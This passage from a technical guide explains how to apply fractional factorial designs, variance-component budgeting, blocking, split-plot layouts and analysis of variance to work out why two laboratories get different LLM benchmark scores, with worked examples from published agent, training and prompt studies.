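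A little algebra gives the complete list of aliases. Multiplying any column by itself produces a column of +1s, written I. Multiplying both sides of D = AB by D therefore gives I = ABD, and E = AC gives I = ACE in the same way. The product of ABD and ACE is BCDE, because the two As cancel. Together these make the design's defining relation:

$$I = ABD = ACE = BCDE$$

Each product of letters in it is called a word. Multiplying the whole relation by an effect gives that effect's aliases:

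| Main effect | Aliases |
|---|---|
| A (extraction) | BD, CE, ABCDE |
| B (template) | AD, CDE, ABCE |
| C (temperature) | AE, BDE, ABCD |
| D (token limit) | AB, BCE, ACDE |
| E (hardware) | AC, BCD, ABDE |

Pashley and Bind show that the expected value of each estimate is the main effect plus all its aliases. For the token limit, that is 0 + (−2) + 0 + 0 = −2.

The laboratories have a warning sign, because their five estimates add up to −9 but their scores differ by only −7. Without interactions among three or five factors, the true main effects would add up to the gap between the scores. A mismatch larger than the noise therefore means that either such an interaction or an alias is distorting the results. Equivalently, the five estimates predict a score of 72 for Lab A's own configuration, which isn't among the eight runs and scores 70.

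This warning doesn't show which estimate is wrong, and it doesn't always appear. If extraction also interacted with temperature by +2 points, the hardware would seem to raise the score by 2 points, the estimates would add up to −7, and both errors would go unnoticed.

Experience suggests that interactions usually involve factors that matter on their own, which helps in guessing which alias is real. JMP's *Fractional Factorial Designs* describes an experiment on semiconductor wafers in which one estimate could have reflected either the interaction of gas flow and temperature or that of two power settings. The power settings were the better guess because both had large main effects and the other two factors didn't. By the same reasoning, Lab A and Lab B should suspect the interaction of extraction and template, because those settings have the largest undisputed effects. This is only a guess,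 and the token limit could still be responsible. Running Lab A's configuration with Lab B's token limit would be a better test. A score of 70 would rule out the token limit as the cause, at least in that setup.

### Resolution III, IV and V

The resolution of a design is the length of the shortest word in its defining relation, written as a Roman numeral. Box and Hunter define the three common cases:

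- Resolution III: no main effect is an alias of another main effect, but some are aliases of two-factor interactions.
- Resolution IV: main effects are also free of two-factor interactions, but some two-factor interactions are aliases of each other.
- Resolution V: main effects and two-factor interactions are all free of one another, but two-factor interactions are aliases of three-factor interactions.

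The eight-run design has resolution III because its shortest words, ABD and ACE, have three letters. Resolution III designs are attractive because they can test up to 7 factors in 8 runs, or 15 in 16. SAS's *The FACTEX Procedure*, the manual for a program that builds designs, warns that they offer no protection against interactions. It recommends resolution V if there are enough resources and resolution IV otherwise, with further runs if an ambiguous interaction turns out to matter.

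A fraction also works well when most of the factors have no effect. In a resolution III design, any two factors form a complete two-by-two experiment, and in a resolution IV design, any three form a complete factorial. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to know in advance which two or three factors matter. Box and Hunter mention a 32-run design in which any three of sixteen factors form a complete factorial.

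Configurations can also be picked at random. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler, 2025) studies this approach for biology, where assembling an exact combination of treatments for each group of cells is laborious. It proves that including each treatment with probability one half is close to optimal, however many factors interact. An evaluator can set most configurations exactly, so has less reason to choose them at random. In 16 random configurations, two factors would typically have matching levels in about 6 or 10 runs instead of 8, which partly mixes their effects together.

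### Adding the mirror image

Lab A and Lab B can improve their design by adding eight runs that reverse every sign in the original eight. Run 1 has the signs − − − + +, so the matching new run has + + + − −. This is the usual remedy for a resolution III design, according to *Foldover Plans for Factorial Designs* (2003), and it raises the resolution to IV.

*Powerful Foldover Designs* (Stallrich, Singh and colleagues, 2025) explains why a foldover works. Reversing every sign reverses the column of each main effect but leaves the product of any two columns unchanged, because two minus signs cancel. Since the longer aliases are zero here, the first eight runs estimate D + AB and the mirror-image runs estimate D − AB. The average of the two estimates is D, and half their difference is AB.

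| Effect | First eight runs | Mirror-image runs | All sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (extraction) | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| B (template) | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| C (temperature) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D (token limit) | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| E (hardware) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | −9 | −5 | −7 |

The token limit's effect falls to 0, and the interaction between extraction and template is (−2 − 2)/2 = −2. The sum now matches the gap between the laboratories.

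Stallrich and colleagues used a mirrored design for an ethylene production experiment with eight factors and a budget of 20 runs because they didn't know how many interactions to expect or how large they would be. If only one factor is in doubt, an experimenter can instead repeat the eight runs with that factor's signs reversed. Doing this for the token limit would also give the right answer, but the hardware would remain an alias of the interaction between extraction and temperature.

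For Lab A and Lab B, the mirror-image runs need no new model answers if scoring takes place after the model has finished. Run 7 and the mirror image of run 1 have the same template, temperature, token limit and hardware, and differ only in the extraction rule. Each of the other seven mirror-image runs also matches one of the original runs in everything except extraction. The laboratories can therefore produce all sixteen scores by applying both extraction rules to the outputs of the first eight runs, which takes 8 × 300 = 2,400 model answers before any repeats.

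Some ambiguity remains. Only the word BCDE survives in the combined design, so three pairs of interactions are aliases:

- template × temperature and token limit × hardware
- template × token limit and temperature × hardware
- template × hardware and temperature × token limit.

Each pair includes exactly one interaction with hardware. If hardware doesn't interact with any other factor, the other interaction in each pair can be estimated directly, including the one between temperature and token limit, which there is some reason to expect. The experimenter chooses which factor gets which letter, so it makes sense to pair each plausible interaction with an implausible one.

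### Designs that include both laboratories' configurations

The sixteen configurations include Lab A's setup, with all signs −, and Lab B's, with all signs +. The first eight included only Lab B's. Having both helps explain the gap. If Lab A's configuration no longer scores about 70 when the laboratories rerun it, something they haven't recorded must have changed. Running both also measures the gap directly, so any difference between it and the sum of the main effects must come from noise or from interactions among three or more factors.

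It's easy to check whether a fraction includes both. With all signs +, every word equals +1, so Lab B's configuration is in the fraction only if every word in the defining relation has a plus sign. With all signs −, a word equals +1 if it has an even number of letters and −1 if it has an odd number. Both configurations are therefore in the fraction exactly when every word has a plus sign and an even length. These are the main choices for five factors:

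| Configurations | Defining relation | Resolution | Laboratories' own setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | I = ABD = ACE = BCDE | III | Lab B only |
| 16 | I = BCDE | IV | both |
| 16 | I = ABCDE | V | Lab B only |
| 32 | none | full factorial | both |

Changing the resolution V design to I = −ABCDE would include Lab A's setup but exclude Lab B's. An experimenter who wants resolution V and both setups can add the missing one as a seventeenth configuration, which slightly complicates the analysis but does no harm.

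No useful eight-run design for five factors includes both setups. Any two four-letter words made from five letters share three of them, so their product has only two letters. If that product were DE, for example, the token limit and the hardware would be aliases of each other. The laboratories could accept this and always switch the two settings together, treating them as one factor. With the resulting four factors, the rule D = ABC would give an eight-run design that has resolution IV and includes both setups. If the combined factor had no effect, the laboratories could probably ignore both settings, though the settings might also have opposite effects that cancel out.

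Six factors fit into 16 runs, a quarter of the 64 possible configurations. Suppose the laboratories found that their system prompts also differed, and called this factor F. They could write down all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D, then set E = ABC and F = BCD. The words are ABCE, BCDF and their product, ADEF. All have four letters and a plus sign, so the design has resolution IV and includes both laboratories' setups.

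### Three fractional designs in practice

AI researchers have begun to use these designs, though mostly to choose a system's components rather than to explain a gap between two scores. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four additions to a coding agent that writes input files for a geology simulator: a search tool, a check that runs before the agent may finish, a validator the agent can call, and a page of notes on the simulator. They ran a resolution IV design with eight configurations, three times each, on 17 tasks. The score measures how closely the files match a reference, from 0 to 1.

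The search tool lowered the score by 0.037, and the other three effects were within 0.011 of zero. The design's only defining word has four letters and a plus sign, so the fraction includes both the agent with no additions (0.910) and the agent with all four (0.885). The four main effects add up to exactly the difference between those two scores, −0.025. The sum always matches in this design because each main effect estimate includes a three-factor interaction, so the match is not evidence that the estimates are right.

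The published scores also give the three interaction estimates, −0.010, +0.007 and +0.002. Each is the sum of two interactions, so the first, for example, could come from the interaction between the search tool and the final check or from the one between the validator and the notes. Ho and colleagues later ran a configuration from outside the fraction, with everything except the search tool. The main effects predict a score of 0.923, and it scored 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.018 between runs, so the prediction was reasonably accurate.

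The weak point is the choice of tasks, because the agent was already near its ceiling on these 17. Ho and colleagues also tested ten harder tasks, where the additions raised the score from 0.72 to about 0.78. They ran only three of the eight configurations on those tasks, none with the search tool, so its effect there is unknown.

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used a resolution V design to study five changes to how a small language model is built and trained. Sengupta trained each of the design's 16 configurations twice, with different seeds. The outcome is loss, the model's prediction error, so negative effects are improvements. Adding expert layers, of which the model uses only a few at a time, gave the largest improvement (−0.098), followed by a different optimiser (−0.051), a hybrid form of attention (−0.037) and extra normalisation (−0.019).

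The fifth change, a gate on the attention layers, shows why the average over other settings matters. The gate lowered the loss by 0.019 when added by itself to the plain model, so a laboratory testing one change at a time would have adopted it. But it raised the loss by an average of 0.002 over the 16 configurations, a difference within the noise.

Six of the ten interaction estimates were larger than the noise, and the largest were about 0.012. The three largest in the first set of runs kept their signs in the second, so they are probably real. But repeating the runs can't separate aliased effects. The largest estimate could be the interaction of the optimiser with the hybrid attention, or the three-way interaction of the other three changes. The defining relation is a single five-letter word with a plus sign, so the design includes the model with all five changes and excludes the plain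 model. Sengupta had to train the plain model separately to measure the gate's effect without the other changes.

In the third example, *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) screened 15 instructions that people add to prompts, such as "Think through this step by step." Too many instructions can confuse a model, so every prompt had to contain exactly three, which ruled out ordinary fractional designs. There are 455 such prompts, and each experiment ran 21 of them, using Llama 3.1 8B on 200 school mathematics problems. A computer search chose the prompts so that each instruction, and each pair of instructions, appeared about equally often.

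Twenty-one prompts contain 63 pairs of instructions, but there are 105 possible pairs, so at least 42 pairs never appear together and the experiment could reveal little about interactions. It identified two harmful instructions, one to set up equations and one to organise the information in a table. Xie and colleagues then tested the results of nine such designs on new problems. In eight of the nine, the three instructions that looked worst lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points from a baseline of about 83%. The three that looked best raised it by at most 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Prompts chosen at random were about as good as the balanced ones for finding helpful instructions.

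This method suits a long list of optional components, but it works poorly for finding why two laboratories' scores differ, because their setups would rarely satisfy the constraint.

### Are interactions small enough to ignore?

When a study runs every configuration, anyone can test the assumption behind fractions directly by comparing a fraction with the full set. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five components of an agent's scaffold: tool use, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several articles. The score is the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100.

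At first, Liu's results seem to support the assumption. The five main effects alone explain 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores. Adding all ten two-factor interactions raises this to only 93.7% and makes predictions for left-out configurations worse. Liu concludes that the components' effects are mostly additive.

But tool use alone explains 86% of the variation. As Liu acknowledges, the tool component also contains the command for submitting an answer, which partly explains why no configuration without that component scored above 9.9. The other four main effects explain about 5%, and interactions and noise explain the remaining 8%, so interactions might matter as much as main effects for those four components.

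We can use Liu's published scores to work out what smaller experiments would have found. The table shows the main effects calculated from all 32 configurations and from three fractions of them. The eight-run fraction uses the same rules as the one for Lab A and Lab B, with structured reasoning set to the product of tool use and planning, and reflection set to the product of tool use and memory.

| Component | All 32 | Eight runs (III) | With mirror image (IV) | Sixteen runs (V) |
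|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 16.2 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| Planning | −3.3 | −4.8 | −4.5 | −5.1 |
| Memory | −1.9 | −1.7 | −1.5 | −1.6 |
| Structured reasoning | 1.2 | −1.8 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Reflection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

All three fractions show the large effect of tool use and the harm from planning, but the eight-run fraction gives the wrong sign for the effect of structured reasoning. The error comes from a three-factor interaction of −1.3 points and a four-factor interaction of −1.8 points. Experimenters usually assume that interactions of this kind are negligible. The effect of structured reasoning is also aliased with the two-factor interaction between tool use and planning, but that interaction is only 0.1 points in the full data.

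Noise could explain much of this. When Liu repeated some configurations with ten seeds, their scores had standard deviations of roughly 3 to 5 points. By Box and Hunter's formula, the standard error of an effect is $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one score and $N$ is the number of scores. With $\sigma = 4$, that is 2.8 points for eight runs and 1.4 for all 32. A fraction with eight runs is too noisy for effects this small, and even the full experiment can't establish whether structured reasoning helps on average, so the wrong sign isn't strong evidence against fractions.

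The interaction of tool use, structured reasoning and reflection is harder to dismiss because, at 2.4 points, it is larger than the main effects of memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The resolution V design aliases it with the interaction between planning and memory, which would therefore appear to be 3.4 points, although the full data put it at 0.9. An analyst who trusted the label "resolution V" would attribute to planning and memory an effect that comes mostly from the other three components.

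Interactions can also depend on the model. Adding reflection to an agent that already had tools lowered the score by 7.2 points with the 8B model but raised it by 7.2 points with the 70B version of Llama. Both figures come from single runs, but a fraction of the combinations that is safe to rely on for one model may not be safe for another.

### When to run a full factorial on fewer factors

Sometimes it's better to hold one factor fixed and run every combination of the rest. In Liu's data, for example, an agent without tools hardly works on the questions, so half of the 32 configurations are of little practical interest. Keeping tool use switched on leaves 16 configurations, a full factorial in the other four components. In these, structured reasoning and reflection interact by 4.0 points, which is larger in size than any of the four main effects (the largest is planning, at −3.2). Structured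 reasoning and reflection each tend to hurt an agent that lacks the other, but together they do better than either alone.

The interaction needs repeat runs before anyone relies on it. In the four configurations without planning or memory, it was 6.3 points in Liu's first run but averaged about 2 over ten seeds. Still, a fractional design across all five components could not have separated it from the effects aliased with it.

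A smaller full factorial is usually the better choice when there are only three or four factors, since eight or sixteen configurations are few enough to run. It is also safer when the experimenter has a specific reason to expect strong interactions, as with an extraction rule and a template that prescribes the answer's format. A fraction loses its balance if even one of its configurations can't run, but fixing the factor that causes the problem often leaves a smaller full factorial that can be run completely. A fraction makes more sense when there are many factors that probably have little effect.

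Lab A and Lab B can vary the extraction setting by re-scoring, without collecting more model answers. The full factorial on all five factors therefore needs outputs from only 16 combinations of the other four settings, or 4,800 answers. The resolution V design would need at least as many, so the labs have no reason to choose it. The mirrored design needs 2,400.

The same 2,400 answers would also be enough for a full factorial on four factors if the laboratories could first rule out the hardware. They could test this by running Lab B's configuration on Lab A's GPUs. A score close to 63 would mean that the hardware isn't needed to explain the gap. They could then use Lab A's GPUs throughout, run all eight combinations of template, temperature and token limit, and score each set of outputs with both scoring rules. No effect among those four factors would be aliased with another. Until they have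 run that test, the mirrored design is the better choice because it includes hardware as a factor and uses the same number of answers.

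## How many items and repeats to run, and in what order

Lab A and Lab B have chosen the mirrored design, in which they score eight sets of outputs under both extraction rules. They must still decide how many times to run each configuration, on how many items, and in what order. These choices depend on how small an effect they want to detect, and on whether they care about only these 300 items or about similar questions in general.

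### The standard error of an effect

Box and Hunter's formula for the standard error of an effect follows from the fact that, in a balanced two-level design with $N$ runs, each main effect is the difference between two averages of $N/2$ scores. If repeat runs of one configuration have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each average has a variance of $2\sigma^2/N$, and the two variances add:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}+\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

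The same formula holds for interactions. The table uses $\sigma = 1.5$ points, the median in the agent runs by Bjarnason and colleagues. An experimenter has an 80% chance of finding a clear result when the true effect is 2.8 times its standard error, which gives the last column.

| Runs | Standard error | Effect found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (a single pair) | 2.12 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 1.06 | 3.0 |
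| 16 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 0.53 | 1.5 |

Every run helps estimate every effect, so the number of runs needed depends on the smallest effect that matters and hardly at all on the number of factors. Smaller effects need more runs, and detecting a 1-point effect 80% of the time would take about 71.

### Claims about other items

NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy also applies to effects. The formula above covers only the 300 items in the benchmark. A claim that Lab B's extraction rule lowers scores on questions of this kind must also account for how the effect might differ with other items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for planning evaluations that account for this variation.

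Let $s$ be the standard deviation, across items, of the effect on the chance of a correct answer. With $n$ items, the variance of the effect becomes

$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{N}+\frac{s^2}{n}$$

With $s = 0.30$ and $n = 300$, the second term alone gives a standard error of $0.30/\sqrt{300}$, or 1.7 points. An $s$ of this size would arise if switching the setting reliably reversed the result on 27 of the 300 items, with about as many gains as losses. Repeat runs use the same items, so they don't reduce this term. Sixteen runs give a total standard error of 1.9 points, and more runs can't bring it below 1.7.

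Two studies seem to conflict on how much repeats help. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model succeeded every time or failed every time on about 80% of the problems, so rerunning those problems added little information. For a claim about new problems, unlimited repeats would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%.

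Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, instead compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that the noise from generating new answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. For example, when two models each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 6 points if the analyst ignores the pairing. Pairing the results by question reduces it to 4 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well reduces it to 1 or 2.

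The two findings are compatible because pairing removes most of the effect of question difficulty but leaves the noise in the answers. Wang's case is closer to an experiment on settings, which compares a model with itself. In the example above, unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error by 37%, from 2.7 points for a single pair of runs to 1.7.

### Why one run per configuration is not enough

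Four scores from two factors give an average, two main effects and an interaction. These four quantities fit the scores exactly, so the scores can't also be used to estimate the noise. In the earlier table with scores of 70, 70, 68 and 64, the interaction was −2 points. If each score had come from a separate run with $\sigma = 1.5$, the interaction would have a standard error of 1.5 points and could easily be noise, but nobody could tell that from the four scores alone.

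Larger designs have the same problem. Sengupta had 16 configurations and 16 coefficients to estimate, so one training run of each configuration would have left no way to measure noise. Training each one again with a second seed gave 16 differences between identical configurations, which do measure it. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Atul Anand used three runs for each combination of system, item and judge, because a single run can't separate the three-way interaction from the residual noise.

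Some experimenters avoid repeats by assuming that the highest-order interactions are zero and using the estimates of those interactions to measure noise. Liu's agent data suggest that this is risky for benchmarks, because a three-factor interaction was larger than three of the five main effects.

Lab A and Lab B could run only their own two setups several times and assume that the other configurations are about as noisy. A run-to-run standard deviation calculated from three scores is typically off by about half its value. The 24 items that changed between Lab A's two runs can be used to estimate it to within about 10%, provided that the items vary independently. That estimate leaves out anything that moves a whole run up or down, such as an overloaded server that cuts answers short, so the laboratories still need repeats at different times.

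The repeats also have to be independent. Anand's requests went through a gateway that stored responses, and at first 99.8% of the repeated judgments came back as identical copies. Anand detected this by logging each response's identifier; otherwise the judges would have looked perfectly consistent. A fixed seed can also make repeats identical. In *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, Fang and colleagues ran a diffusion language model ten times with one seed and got identical results. When they changed only the seed, pairs of runs differed on 12% of the questions in PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

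### Dividing a budget with a decision study

A decision study uses the variance components from a small pilot to calculate the standard error that other designs would have. The method comes from educational testing, where testers use it to help decide how many questions and examiners a test needs.

Suppose a pilot gives the laboratories the values above, and they can afford 4,800 answers. They are free to use fewer items or to write more:

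| Items | Runs | Error from run-to-run variation | Error from choice of items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 32 | 0.75 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 300 | 16 | 0.75 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 600 | 8 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The error from run-to-run variation depends only on the total number of answers, because a run on fewer items is noisier. For a claim about questions in general, the laboratories should therefore spend their money on new items rather than more repeats. For a claim about the existing 300 items, only the third column matters, and the laboratories should run all 300 as many times as they can afford.

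The comparison changes if new items cost money. Zhou and colleagues let $c_p$ be the cost of a new problem with a reliable test and $c_g$ the cost of one answer. For a single model's score, the best number of runs per problem is then

$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mu_w\,c_p}{\sigma_b^2\,c_g}}$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average variance of a single attempt at a fixed problem, and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the success rate between problems. If new problems are free, one run of each is best. On their benchmark, repeats began to pay once a problem cost more than about 3.5 answers, and five runs were optimal at a cost of about 88. The same formula works for the difference between two settings if $s^2$ replaces $\sigma_b^2$. Since $s^2$ is usually smaller, a comparison justifies more repeats than a single score does. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs, mainly because a single run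 can't supply the components.

*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) also covers budgets too small to run every task. Its method bounds the error using disagreements between repeats of a task, so the interval is narrower when the repeats agree.

The calculation can also include templates and judges. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives an example with simulated data in which language models grade short texts. One call per text gives a reliability of 0.74, which is again the share of variation that comes from lasting differences, here between the texts. Five repeats of the same prompt and model raise this only to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models give 0.88.

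Running more items doesn't reduce some errors, such as those that come from using a single judge. When Anand scored answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, with the benchmark's own instructions for judges, two judges on 30 items were as reliable as one judge on 77 (0.75 in both cases). With one judge, no number of items would have raised reliability to 0.80. Replacing a generic rubric with the benchmark's own template, scale and reference answers mattered even more, cutting the number of judges that would be needed for 0.80 from 18 to 3 at no extra cost per call.

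### Messing's total evaluation error

Solomon Messing, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, builds a general framework on decision studies and calls it Total Evaluation Error. In outline, a score is the sum of an overall mean, a contribution from each item, prompt wording and judge, a contribution from each pair of these, and a remainder that differs between repeats. With $N$ items, $V$ wordings, $M$ judges and $R$ repeats, all crossed, the average score then has the variance

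$$\frac{\sigma_I^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_V^2}{V}+\frac{\sigma_J^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_{IV}^2}{NV}+\frac{\sigma_{IJ}^2}{NM}+\frac{\sigma_{VJ}^2}{VM}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{NVMR}$$

where the subscripts $I$, $V$ and $J$ stand for items, wordings and judges. Three of the terms don't contain $N$. An evaluator who uses one wording and one judge and keeps adding items gets an ever narrower interval around a value that may be wrong. Messing simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. Ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the target value only 78% of the time with 2,000 matches, whereas the framework's intervals contained it at least 95% of the time.

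The calculation rests on three assumptions. The items, wordings and judges must resemble random draws from the population the claim is about. Three-way interactions must be small, and each was under 2% on the safety data below. The contributions must also add up on the scale of the score itself, which is only approximately true for answers that are either right or wrong.

In the April 2026 version, Messing applied the framework to AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The experiment crossed 141 model responses with 5 prompt wordings, 3 temperatures, 3 judges and 8 repeats, for 50,760 calls that cost about $12. Disagreement among judges over particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance, while wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. The 44% becomes 87% if the analysis uses log-odds instead of probabilities.

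Returns diminish quickly as a design adds wordings, judges and repeats. Compared with a baseline of one wording, one judge and one run, a design with three wordings and three judges requires 9 times as many judgments and has a standard error 49% lower. A design with five wordings, three judges and eight repeats requires 120 times as many judgments as the baseline but lowers the error by only about 3% more.

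The best use of the budget was different for MMLU, which needs no judge. Items accounted for 43.4% of the variance and wording for 0.5%. Averaging over 200 items divides the item share by 200, to about 0.2%, but does not reduce any part of the wording share that shifts all the items together. Messing therefore added items until all 200 were in use, then added wordings. In simulations, this halved the error of the usual single-prompt evaluation on the same budget. Running each item three times with one prompt wasted two-thirds of the calls.

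These results depend heavily on which prompt wordings the experimenter includes. A later version of the paper excludes a fifth MMLU wording, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter and so caused many responses to be cut off. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the final error to 70%.

The later version also treats harnesses the way it treats wordings. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models with six harnesses. The leaderboard's intervals, which reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once Messing added the variation from models suiting some harnesses better than others (a standard deviation of 3.5 points), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. These wider intervals are right for asking whether one model would beat another in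 some other harness, but too wide for Lab A and Lab B, which are interested in two particular harnesses.

Messing's framework leaves out the interaction between the tested system and the judge. Anand's results suggest that the omission is serious for evaluations that score each answer against a rubric, because this interaction is what limits a single judge on MT-Bench. The framework also cannot show whether the items cover the ability they are supposed to measure.

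### The order of the runs

Suppose a software update lowers every score by 2 points halfway through sixteen runs, and the GPU type has no effect. If the laboratories do all eight H100 runs before the eight A100 runs, the A100 average will be 2 points lower. With a standard error of 0.75, this false effect would look convincing.

Running the configurations in random order protects against this on average. About four runs of each GPU type would then fall after the update. Over many experiments, the error in the hardware effect would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 points.

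Blocking works better when the experimenter can guess where conditions might change. A block is a group of runs made under similar conditions, for example on one day. NIST's *Randomized block designs* gives the example of engineers who want to compare four treatments of silicon wafers but know that every furnace firing is different. They put one wafer of each treatment into each firing, so differences between firings affect all four treatments equally. NIST's general rule is "Block what you can, randomize what you cannot."

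The eight-run design and its mirror image make good blocks. Lab A and Lab B can score the mirror image from saved outputs, but generating fresh outputs for it also gives them a second run of every combination of the other four settings. Suppose they do the first eight runs on Monday and the mirror image on Tuesday, with the update in between:

| Order | Loss in H100 average | Loss in A100 average | False hardware effect |
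|---|---|---|---|
| All H100 runs, then all A100 runs | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Eight runs, then their mirror image | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each factor has four runs at each level on each day, so the update lowers the averages at both levels equally and biases none of the main effects. The two-factor interactions are also unbiased. However, the difference between the two days can't be separated from some three-factor interactions. If those interactions are negligible, both days should have the same average score, and a difference of 2 points is a warning that something changed (possibly the model itself, if a provider serves it). The laboratories should still randomise the order within each day, in case a change comes partway through.

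For settings that go out with each request, such as the template and temperature, the harness can shuffle requests from many configurations together so that a change in the service affects every configuration at about the same time. This requires a record of when the service handled each request. Zhou and colleagues couldn't check for drift because they sent their requests as batch jobs and couldn't see the processing order.

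### Settings that are costly to switch

Changing the GPU may mean reserving another machine and loading the model again, so it makes sense to switch the GPU rarely and vary the other settings in between. Statisticians call this a split-plot design because Fisher developed it for farms, where a treatment such as irrigation had to cover a whole field but fertilizer could vary between parts of it. In a benchmark study, each session on one machine corresponds to a whole field.

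In *Split-Plot Designs*, Jones and Nachtsheim recommend split-plot designs partly because they take less time. If each setup takes 30 minutes and each run takes 10, sixteen runs would take 640 minutes with a new setup before every run, but 280 minutes in four sessions of four runs with one setup per session.

This makes the estimate of the GPU effect less precise. Anything peculiar to a session affects all its runs, so repeating runs within the session doesn't average it out. Suppose sessions vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, on top of the 1.5 points between runs. A few sessions also give a poor estimate of how much sessions vary, and the last column of the table allows for this.

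| Sessions | Runs in each | Minutes | Standard error of GPU effect | Smallest clear GPU effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 220 | 1.6 | none |
| 4 | 4 | 280 | 1.25 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 2 | 400 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 1 | 640 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

With only two sessions, each GPU type runs in a single session, so the effect of GPU type can't be separated from the effect of session. Eight sessions are probably the best compromise in this example. The laboratories should also restart the server between sessions that use the same GPU type, because otherwise those sessions are effectively one long session. Settings that vary evenly within every session, such as the template, keep a standard error of 0.75 because the differences between sessions cancel.

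A split-plot design therefore has two kinds of error, one for the settings that change between sessions and another for those that change within them. NIST's *How can I account for nested variation (restricted randomization)?* warns that an analysis with only one error term can lead to invalid conclusions. Jones and Nachtsheim give an example in which it reverses all of them. Engineers tested four coatings for steel bars at three furnace temperatures, heating the furnace six times with one bar of each coating inside. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the factor had no effect:

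| Effect | Correct analysis | One error term |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.209 | 0.003 |
| Coating | 0.002 | 0.386 |
| Temperature × coating | 0.024 | 0.852 |

The wrong analysis treated 24 bars as 24 independent tests of temperature, although the engineers had set the furnace only six times. It also counted the differences between heatings as error when testing the coatings, which hid a real effect.

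Lab A and Lab B could make the same mistake by counting their re-scored outputs as independent runs. Scoring eight sets of outputs under two rules gives sixteen scores but only eight independent runs. The standard error for the template, temperature, token limit and hardware effects is therefore close to 1.06 points, not 0.75. The extraction effect has a smaller standard error than either figure because the labs apply both rules to the same text.

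### When another setting changes along with the factor

Random order doesn't help if a second setting changes every time the factor does. In the GPU comparison by Fang and colleagues, for example, the batch size was 1 in some runs and 32 in others. Two more of their experiments on the model LLaDA had the same mismatch, although the researchers meant to vary only one factor at a time. Both used HumanEval. One varied the number of steps in which the model refines its answer, and the other varied how strongly the model is guided towards the prompt.

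Other evidence can sometimes support part of such a result. Varying the number of steps gave LLaDA's scores a standard deviation of 12.6 points. The same experiment on the newer LLaDA-1.5, for which the paper lists no such mismatch, gave 14.2 points, so the number of steps probably does matter. The guidance experiments are harder to interpret because the standard deviation was 4.3 points for LLaDA and 11.2 for LLaDA-1.5. The batch size could have hidden part of the effect in LLaDA, or the two models could differ.

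A harness that picks its batch size to fit the available memory could create the same problem for Lab A and Lab B, since their GPUs may have different amounts of memory. They should set the batch size explicitly and log the value each run uses. If one GPU can't fit the other's batch size, they can run both at the smaller size, or treat GPU and batch size as a single factor and accept that the experiment won't separate their effects.

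## Computing effects and variance shares from the results

Once the runs are finished, the laboratories need to work out how much each setting contributed to the differences in scores. The standard method is Fisher's analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores into one part for each factor, one for each interaction and a remainder for run-to-run variation. Zhang and colleagues' experiment on models and harnesses is small enough to analyse by hand, and they published the score of every run.

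### An analysis of variance by hand

Each of three models ran twice with each of three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, sampled to keep roughly the same mix of difficulty as the full 500. The models had almost equal scores on a public coding leaderboard when Zhang and colleagues chose them. The first two harnesses are the minimal and improved ones described earlier, and each harness adds features to the one before. The full harness adds making the model check its own work and returning to a saved state when something goes wrong. The two numbers in each cell are the percentages of tasks solved in the first and second runs.

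| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52, 53 | 57, 56 | 66, 65 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55, 55 | 59, 58 | 64, 63 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52, 52 | 59, 59 | 61, 60 | 57.2 |
| Mean | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

In the notation of *MedicalHarness*, each score is a sum of five parts:

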